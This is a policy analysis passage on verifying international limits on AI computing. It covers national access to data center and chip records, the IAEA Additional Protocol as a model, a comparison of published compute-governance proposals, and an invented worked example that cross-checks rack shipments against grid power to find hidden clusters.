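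Chinese authorities probably have better records of data centers in China than American regulators have of those in the United States. Chinese rules require an energy review before the construction of any project that would use at least 5 million kWh a year. That is an average of about 570 kW, far below the 50 or 75 MW thresholds in American grid rules. Some local governments may also know which chips a site uses. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers with Chinese chips, and someone would presumably have to check the chips to apply that discount correctly.

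China's central government may not learn everything that local officials know, as the survival of Bitcoin mining after the 2021 ban suggests. But it has the legal power to ask for the records, and it could punish an official or company that lied.

Foreign governments have no right to compel records held in China. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations to give data stored in the country to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without the government's permission. A Chinese server maker that answered an American request without permission could be fined in China.

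The United States has gained limited access by controlling exports. American officials visit some Chinese buyers to check how they use American goods, and the Chinese commerce ministry arranges the visits. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it could restrict exports to a buyer whose government blocked a check for 60 days, and ban nearly all of them after another 60 days. More visits followed, and in August 2023 BIS removed 27 Chinese entities from its list of buyers that it could not verify.

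American export licences can also require a Chinese buyer to supervise its users. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, companies that receive certain chips have to screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. But both arrangements cover only American goods, so they will cover fewer sites, and the United States will have less to withhold, if China relies more on its own chips.

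### Why agreement between records may not reassure a rival

When a company wants to hide something, a domestic regulator usually checks its records against those of other companies that have no reason to help it. If a developer had to falsify four records (from its assembler, transformer supplier, utility and gas company) and each forgery independently had a 50 percent chance of passing, all four would pass only about 6 percent of the time.

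This protection largely disappears if the government itself wants to cheat, because it could order all four companies to falsify their records so that they match. A Chinese utility's meter readings could help Beijing catch a disobedient developer, but by themselves they would give Washington little reason to believe Beijing was keeping an agreement.

China would have the same doubts about American and Taiwanese records, and might also suspect that they omit military or intelligence sites.

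Some records remain useful between rivals because the verifying country, or a third country, holds them. For example, Dutch records of ASML's deliveries can help estimate how many chips China can make. For anything a country both makes and uses at home, the verifier needs a right to inspect on site.

### What a treaty could add

The nuclear inspection system faced a similar problem after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they had been visiting. The inspectors had mainly checked nuclear material that Iraq had declared. In 1997, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and wider access in countries that accept it.

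The protocol combines several duties:

1. The country describes every building on its nuclear sites, and declares where companies make certain specialised equipment and on what scale.
2. Every three months, it reports exports of listed equipment, including the quantity, the date and the place where the buyer intends to use it.
3. If the IAEA asks, the importing country has to confirm what the exporter reported.
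4. Inspectors can request access to a declared site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection.
5. The country may protect commercial secrets during a visit, for example by covering a control panel, but it still has to help the inspectors answer their question.

Companies report to the IAEA through their governments. In the United States, many send their forms to the Commerce Department, which also controls chip exports. The department was asking for public comments on these forms in November 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*. An AI agreement could use the same route for reports from assemblers and equipment makers, and false reports would be punishable under national law.

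The duty to declare can by itself lead a government to disclose secret work. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, South Korea told the IAEA that some of its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier.

The matching reports from exporters and importers would be especially valuable for AI servers, and they would give Malaysia the names it has been asking for. But the protocol doesn't require reports of individual sales within a country. An AI agreement would have to require them, or most Chinese servers in China and many American servers in the United States would be missing from the records.

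Inspectors would also need faster access than they do for nuclear verification. Traces of enriched uranium can stay on walls and equipment for years, so a day's notice often doesn't help a cheater much. An AI operator can stop a training run and start a permitted program in minutes, but couldn't easily remove thousands of servers in a day. The Additional Protocol's 24-hour notice period may therefore be short enough for counting chips, but not for checking how they are being used. For that, the verifier would need meters or other monitoring devices that keep running between visits.

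The protocol has serious limits even for nuclear material. It bars the IAEA from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors need a reason for many of their visits. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but the recognised nuclear powers chose weaker terms for themselves. The American version excludes anything that affects national security, and China's mainly covers its nuclear trade with countries that have no nuclear weapons. The United States and China also have the most AI computing, so an AI agreement with similar exceptions would leave out much of what it was meant to verify.

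A country can also stop cooperating. Iran applied the protocol for a few years, stopped in 2006, resumed in 2016 under its nuclear agreement and stopped again in 2021. The IAEA can report such a country to the UN Security Council, but it can't force its way into a site, and China and the United States could each veto any action against themselves. An AI agreement would still provide an early and fairly clear warning, because refusing to admit inspectors within the agreed time would itself be a violation.

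### Present and missing authority

| Source | Main jurisdictions | Authority today | Authority still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip designers and server sellers | United States | BIS can demand export records and punish false ones | Routine reports of domestic sales, and a duty to share records abroad |
| Taiwanese assemblers | Taiwan, the United States, and countries with factories, such as Mexico | American export law; Taiwanese law on false documents, with server controls on the way | Reports of every server and its final user, wherever the factory is |
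| Resellers and data centers in Southeast Asia | Malaysia, Singapore, and the United States through export law | Malaysian export permits; Singaporean fraud law; American licences | A register of chips already in each country, and quick access to sellers' records |
| Power equipment makers outside China | United States, European countries, Japan, South Korea | Customs, tax and competition investigations; some supply chain surveys | Routine reports of large orders with delivery addresses |
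| American grid records | Federal and state governments | Each can demand part of the record | One national collection, and permission to use it for an AI rule |
| European grid and data center records | European Union and its members | Annual operator reports, with an exemption for defence | Checks against utilities' customer lists, and details of chips and users |
| Chinese chips, servers, power equipment and grid records | China | Beijing can demand almost everything; outsiders can demand nothing | Declarations to an international body, inspections at short notice, and monitoring devices that China can't alter unnoticed |

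## Existing proposals and a worked cross-check of the records

A government that gained all the missing powers would still have to decide which records to demand. Published proposals give only partial guidance because they focus on chips and cover the companies that build servers or supply power in much less detail.

### What eight proposals would collect

All eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would track chip production or register chip locations. Seven would send inspectors to data centers, and five would monitor electricity consumption. The two with the highest limits on training are *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre.

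| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Records of chips and servers | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Chip register, sales records of chip and server makers | Search for unusual loads |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | Tracking from production onward | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | Chip register | Monitoring of consumption |
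| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | Tracking from production, chip register | None |
| Wasil and colleagues | No figure | Chip register, customs and financial data | Monitoring of consumption |
| Harack and colleagues | No figure | Tracking from production, chip register | Monitoring of consumption |
| Baker and colleagues | No figure | Tracking from production, chip register, supplier documents | Meters inside data centers |
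| Scher and Thiergart | No figure | Tracking from production, chip register, financial data | Monitoring, with doubts about small sites |

The thresholds for the bans differ by a factor of 1,000, but some proposals also set lower thresholds for licensing or monitoring, which are much closer together. *A Narrow Path* would require licenses for clusters faster than 10^17 FLOP/s, and *Keep the Future Human* for those faster than 10^18 FLOP/s. Both would cover a single Vera Rubin rack, which has a peak speed of 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues would require approval for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, which the same rack could exceed in a little over six hours. Under any of these three proposals, an assembler would have to report every Rubin rack it ships.

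Scher and colleagues describe the most detailed register. Each country would have 120 days to list the location, type, quantity, serial numbers and network connections of the chips in its clusters, and would update the list every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the approval of an international technical body. Broken chips would count as working until that body certified their destruction.

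To check the register, national authorities would obtain several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and server companies. Foreign inspectors would check samples of these records. Scher and colleagues name Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo as examples of server companies. A real list would also need contract manufacturers that sell directly to customers, such as Foxconn and Quanta.

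Wasil and colleagues include energy monitoring among ten verification methods. A government could measure consumption with devices on the grid or obtain a rival's grid data through espionage. They compare this with how economists have used electricity consumption to question China's reported growth. They also suggest comparing a region's chip imports with the needs of its declared data centers, since a large surplus of chips would suggest an undeclared data center. They acknowledge that each method can be evaded, for example by building a data center inside a power plant, buying through shell companies or using older chips that never appear in new customs data.

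*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can divide training among distant sites with little loss, and that better algorithms will quickly reduce the computing a dangerous model needs. If so, a verifier would have to monitor small data centers as well as large ones. Harack and colleagues think states can learn the "broad shape" of a rival's investments in computing and power without the rival's help, but can't reliably learn what its computers are doing. They judge that states couldn't verify rules on data center computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Verification would require special monitoring hardware in data centers and a jointly checked facility that could examine secret data without revealing it.

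### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues start with four questions. Did the operator describe its declared work correctly? Did that work follow the rules? Did declared sites do any undeclared work? Are there any undeclared sites? They call a set of methods a "layer" only if it could answer all four without help from the others, and they propose six:

1. security features inside the chips;
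2. devices that copy the data passing between chips;
3. sensors that measure power or other physical signals, combined with re-running some of the work;
4. programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence agencies.

The last three layers rely on the number of people involved in AI development. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. Someone planning a violation might need only a small, carefully chosen part of such a team, so the protection is uncertain. But these layers need little new technology, and Baker and colleagues expect them to be ready first.

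Baker and colleagues list documents from data center suppliers as one of 15 supplements to the six layers. Supplements are methods that answer only part of a question or that an evader could clearly get around, but they can still force an evader to take other risks. For instance, an owner who hid a data center underwater to avoid satellites would probably have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one there, and that company's employees could report it.

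Supplier records may deserve a higher place than this. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest answer to the four questions, because a sensible evader will choose the easiest way to cheat. For many systems, the weakest answer will be the one about undeclared sites. A meter or network tap can't help at a building that nobody knows about. Even with chips that block forbidden work, the verifier must first find chip factories and perhaps older clusters. Sales and connection records are among the few sources that could lead a verifier to an undeclared site without an informant.

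Baker and colleagues account for chips instead of electricity. They say both are hard to hide in large quantities, but high-end AI chips have few other uses, while almost every business buys electricity.

### Tracking chips or data centers

Scher and Thiergart make three arguments for tracking chips. The first is that a government could hide the data centers that matter. They estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Twenty such sites could replace one large site with 100,000 chips. Even if this made a run 30 percent more expensive, a government could easily afford it. It might not need the public grid either, since the United States alone has at least 100 naval reactors, each able to produce tens of megawatts or more.

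Their second argument is that the rules are really about chips. In 2024, AI used less than a fifth of data centers' electricity. Inspectors who visited every medium-sized data center would spend most of their time at sites without AI chips, and some of those sites would hold government secrets. Finally, fewer than 20 factories make the chips, so tracking can begin there.

These arguments are convincing for new chips, but they don't solve the problem of chips that companies sold before tracking began, as Scher and colleagues recognise in the later proposal. They argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, even if old chips soon become a small share of the total. The world may now have around 60 million H100-equivalents. If a search found 99.9 percent of them, the remaining 60,000 could still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month. Scher and colleagues also doubt that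 asking owners to come forward would be enough, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips.

Old sales records can identify the first buyers of these chips. If the chips have been resold a few times or smuggled, the verifier has to look for the buildings that house them, the power they use and the people who work with them. Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be at different cluster sizes. The table shows their ratings for sales records and electricity.

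| H100-equivalents | Sales records, for the country's own authorities | Sales records, for foreign inspectors | Electricity, for the country's own authorities | Electricity, for foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | Very useful | Very useful | No rating | No rating |
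| 100 | Somewhat useful | Very useful | No rating | No rating |
| 16 | Somewhat useful | Very useful | No rating | No rating |

They rate electricity data higher for foreign inspectors than for domestic authorities, perhaps because a country's own police and regulators have better ways to find a large site. The data is also less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments may be more willing to share it. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned one into a data center.

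Under the proposal's ambitious timetable, authorities would find all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within 100 days. Finding smaller clusters would take up to two years. The ten-day target depends heavily on sales records, so countries without them, such as Malaysia, would struggle to meet it.

Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data center construction. They think monitoring construction alone may be enough for domestic regulation, where the government isn't helping to hide data centers. Monitoring both also gives a verifier two estimates of the same company's computing power, and any difference between them is worth investigating.

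### American reporting rules and bills

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 briefly required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The rule applied to clusters in a single data center with network links above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. The order did not require matching reports from server makers or utilities, so the government would have had little to check the owners' reports against.

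The threshold was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s using 8-bit numbers, or 100,000 using 16-bit numbers. Eighty Vera Rubin racks using 8-bit numbers would now reach it and draw only about 18 MW. A developer could also have divided a large run among several sites below the threshold. Scher and Thiergart recommended a lower threshold and inspections to check the reports.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department never adopted the rule that would have made regular reports compulsory.

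Members of Congress have since made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which was law in early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. These measures deal mainly with models and their developers. The regulator could still enforce them more easily if it knew where the large clusters were, and it might need separate authority to collect records from server makers and utilities.

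The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026, asks the US government to support tools to help "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools could include a register of servers and power connections, but the letter doesn't specifically call for one. Amodo's newsletter article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls such tools "AI verification technologies" and argues that they would let both countries slow down without trusting each other.

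### A worked cross-check

All figures in the following example are invented. Assemblers report that a cloud company has received 700 racks with 72 GPUs each. The verifier assumes that each rack draws 130 kW, roughly the figure for NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, and that cooling and power conversion add 20 percent. The company has one declared site, and its utility reports a 60 MW connection.

- Servers: 700 × 130 kW = 91 MW
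- Whole site: 91 MW × 1.2 ≈ 109 MW
- Difference: 109 MW − 60 MW = 49 MW

The connection can supply about 384 racks at full power, which leaves 316 racks that it can't. Those 316 contain almost 23,000 GPUs, enough for a training run of about 10^26 FLOP in a month using 8-bit arithmetic.

The verifier should first check whether the power assumptions could be wrong. The 700 racks would fit within 60 MW if each drew at most 71 kW, or 55 percent of the assumed figure. AI data centers often use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, but even at 60 percent this company would need 66 MW. A small error in the overhead therefore doesn't explain the gap. Deliberately limiting every rack's power could explain it, though the racks would run somewhat slower.

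Most innocent explanations have a guilty counterpart that looks similar on paper.

| Where the 316 racks might be | Innocent explanation | Guilty explanation | Evidence that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| In storage | The utility will enlarge the connection next year | The boxes contain replicas | The power schedule in the connection agreement, and electronic tests of racks that the inspector chooses |
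| At another site | The company rents space in a declared data center | The company has an undeclared building | The rental contract, and the other site's connection and meter data |
| With another company | The company sold them and hasn't updated the register | A smuggler has them | The buyer's confirmation and a test on its premises |
| On site, with other power | Permitted gas turbines supply the rest | Unreported generators supply it | Air permits, generator orders and gas deliveries |
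| On site, at reduced power | The owner limits each rack to 71 kW | The limit is a cover story and the racks are elsewhere | Rack meters and a count of the racks |
| Still at the factory | The assembler reported the sale before shipping | The racks went to a different address | The assembler's stock and the carrier's delivery records |

The verifier can begin with the connection agreement, because reading it takes almost no effort. If the agreement provides 60 MW this year and 120 MW next year, and the company has ordered transformers to match, storage becomes the most likely explanation. An inspector then has to test the stored racks. A single test would be enough if all 316 were replicas, but if only a tenth were, the inspector would have to test about 30 randomly chosen racks to very probably find one.

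The utility's meter adds a third number. Suppose the company claims that 384 racks are running and the rest are in storage, and the meter records 36 GWh in 30 days:

- Average site power: 36,000 MWh ÷ 720 hours = 50 MW
- Power for servers: 50 MW ÷ 1.2 ≈ 42 MW
- Racks this could run at full power: 42 MW ÷ 130 kW ≈ 320

The reading is consistent with 384 racks running at 83 percent of full power. It gives no information about the other 316, since racks in another country wouldn't affect this meter. A reading of 12 GWh would be enough for only about 107 racks at full power, which would make the company's claim that 384 were busy hard to believe.

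The first comparison should cover the whole company, because a large cloud company may move racks between sites every week. It also has to cover rented buildings, where the landlord may hold the grid connection and the tenant may own the servers. If the verifier can't match the tenant to the landlord, an honest tenant will appear to have servers without power, and its landlord power without servers.

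Baker and colleagues suggest several increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. Here, the verifier could first ask the company for an explanation. If the explanation was poor, it could inspect the company's warehouse and interview the staff who received the racks, then demand more intrusive access to the company's records and computers. In an extreme case, it could require the company to switch off its clusters during the investigation. This would stop a violation at a declared site but would not affect missing racks in an undeclared building. To find those, the verifier would do better to search other utilities' records for an unexplained load of about 49 MW.

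### When there is power without servers

The opposite discrepancy, in which a site draws more power than its registered racks need, calls for a different investigation. Suppose another company has a 100 MW connection and draws 95 MW on average, but the register lists only 300 racks of the same type at its site. With overhead, those racks need about 47 MW, leaving 48 MW unexplained. Inefficient cooling is an unlikely cause, because the site would need a PUE of 2.4, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 at a typical company data center.

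The extra power might run ordinary servers, a cryptocurrency mine or a factory behind the same meter. It might also run AI servers missing from the register, such as those built with custom chips by an assembler that doesn't report to it. In the worst case, the owner has bought smuggled chips, or has secretly kept chips from before the register began. The unexplained power could supply another 310 racks like the registered ones, or about 31,000 H100s.

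This case is usually easier to settle because the inspector knows which building to visit. Ordinary servers and cryptocurrency machines look different from AI racks, and separate meters for each hall would show where the power goes. If the owner refuses to open a hall, the verifier can ask suppliers what cooling equipment and power shelves they delivered for it.

Unused capacity is much less suspicious. If a site has a 100 MW connection and draws 5 MW, the most likely reason is that construction isn't finished or the developer has no tenant yet. The verifier only has to keep monitoring the meter.

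### How nuclear inspectors handle unexplained differences

Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with this kind of comparison. At the end of each accounting period, a plant measures its uranium or plutonium and compares the result with the stock it should have, which is calculated in much the same way as in the server register. Any difference counts as unaccounted for.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assesses 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses and looks for AI equivalents. One of these tools is the itemised list of nuclear material that each plant must submit. The AI version would be a confidential inventory of a data center's chips, processors, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand it. A national regulator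 could start with the records described above, though rival countries would have less reason to trust the results.

The amount unaccounted for at a nuclear plant is rarely zero, because some material sticks to pipes and equipment and every measurement has an error. The IAEA therefore compares this amount with the error it expects for that type of plant. For plutonium at a reprocessing plant, which separates it from used fuel, the expected standard error is about 1 percent of the amount processed. A plant that handles 8,000 kg a year would have a standard error of 80 kg, although the IAEA assumes that about 8 kg could be enough for a bomb. A loss would have to be about 3.3 times the standard error, or more than 260 kg, for the IAEA to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it while raising false alarms only 5 percent of the time. The IAEA can't rely on accounting alone at such a plant, so it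 also uses cameras, seals and frequent inspections.

A difference with an innocent cause can take years to explain. In 1994, a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, could not account for about 70 kg of plutonium. Much of it was dust inside the sealed boxes where workers handled the material, and the operator spent about two years cleaning and measuring to bring the figure below 10 kg.

Power data has the same weakness. If the standard error of the 109 MW estimate in the first example were 5 percent, or 5.5 MW, a verifier could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 MW or more. The 49 MW gap is far above that threshold, but a company could hide about 115 racks below it, and those racks could do almost 4 × 10^25 FLOP in a month.

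Racks are more like complete fuel assemblies, which inspectors count individually. Counting complete items involves no measurement error, so the tolerance can be close to zero once the verifier has corrected clerical mistakes. A strict limit requires this precision because one missing rack from the example could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three months. A verifier should therefore allow a margin for megawatts but ask for an explanation of every missing rack.

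The checks also have to be frequent. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month, because a country could quickly turn it into a weapon. The 316 missing racks could finish a very large training run in about a month too, so an annual inventory would come too late. The verifier should also keep a running total of the differences between estimated and measured power. Random errors will go in both directions, so if the servers on the company's books need slightly more power than its sites can supply for eight quarters in a row, either the verifier's assumptions are wrong or some of the racks are running elsewhere.
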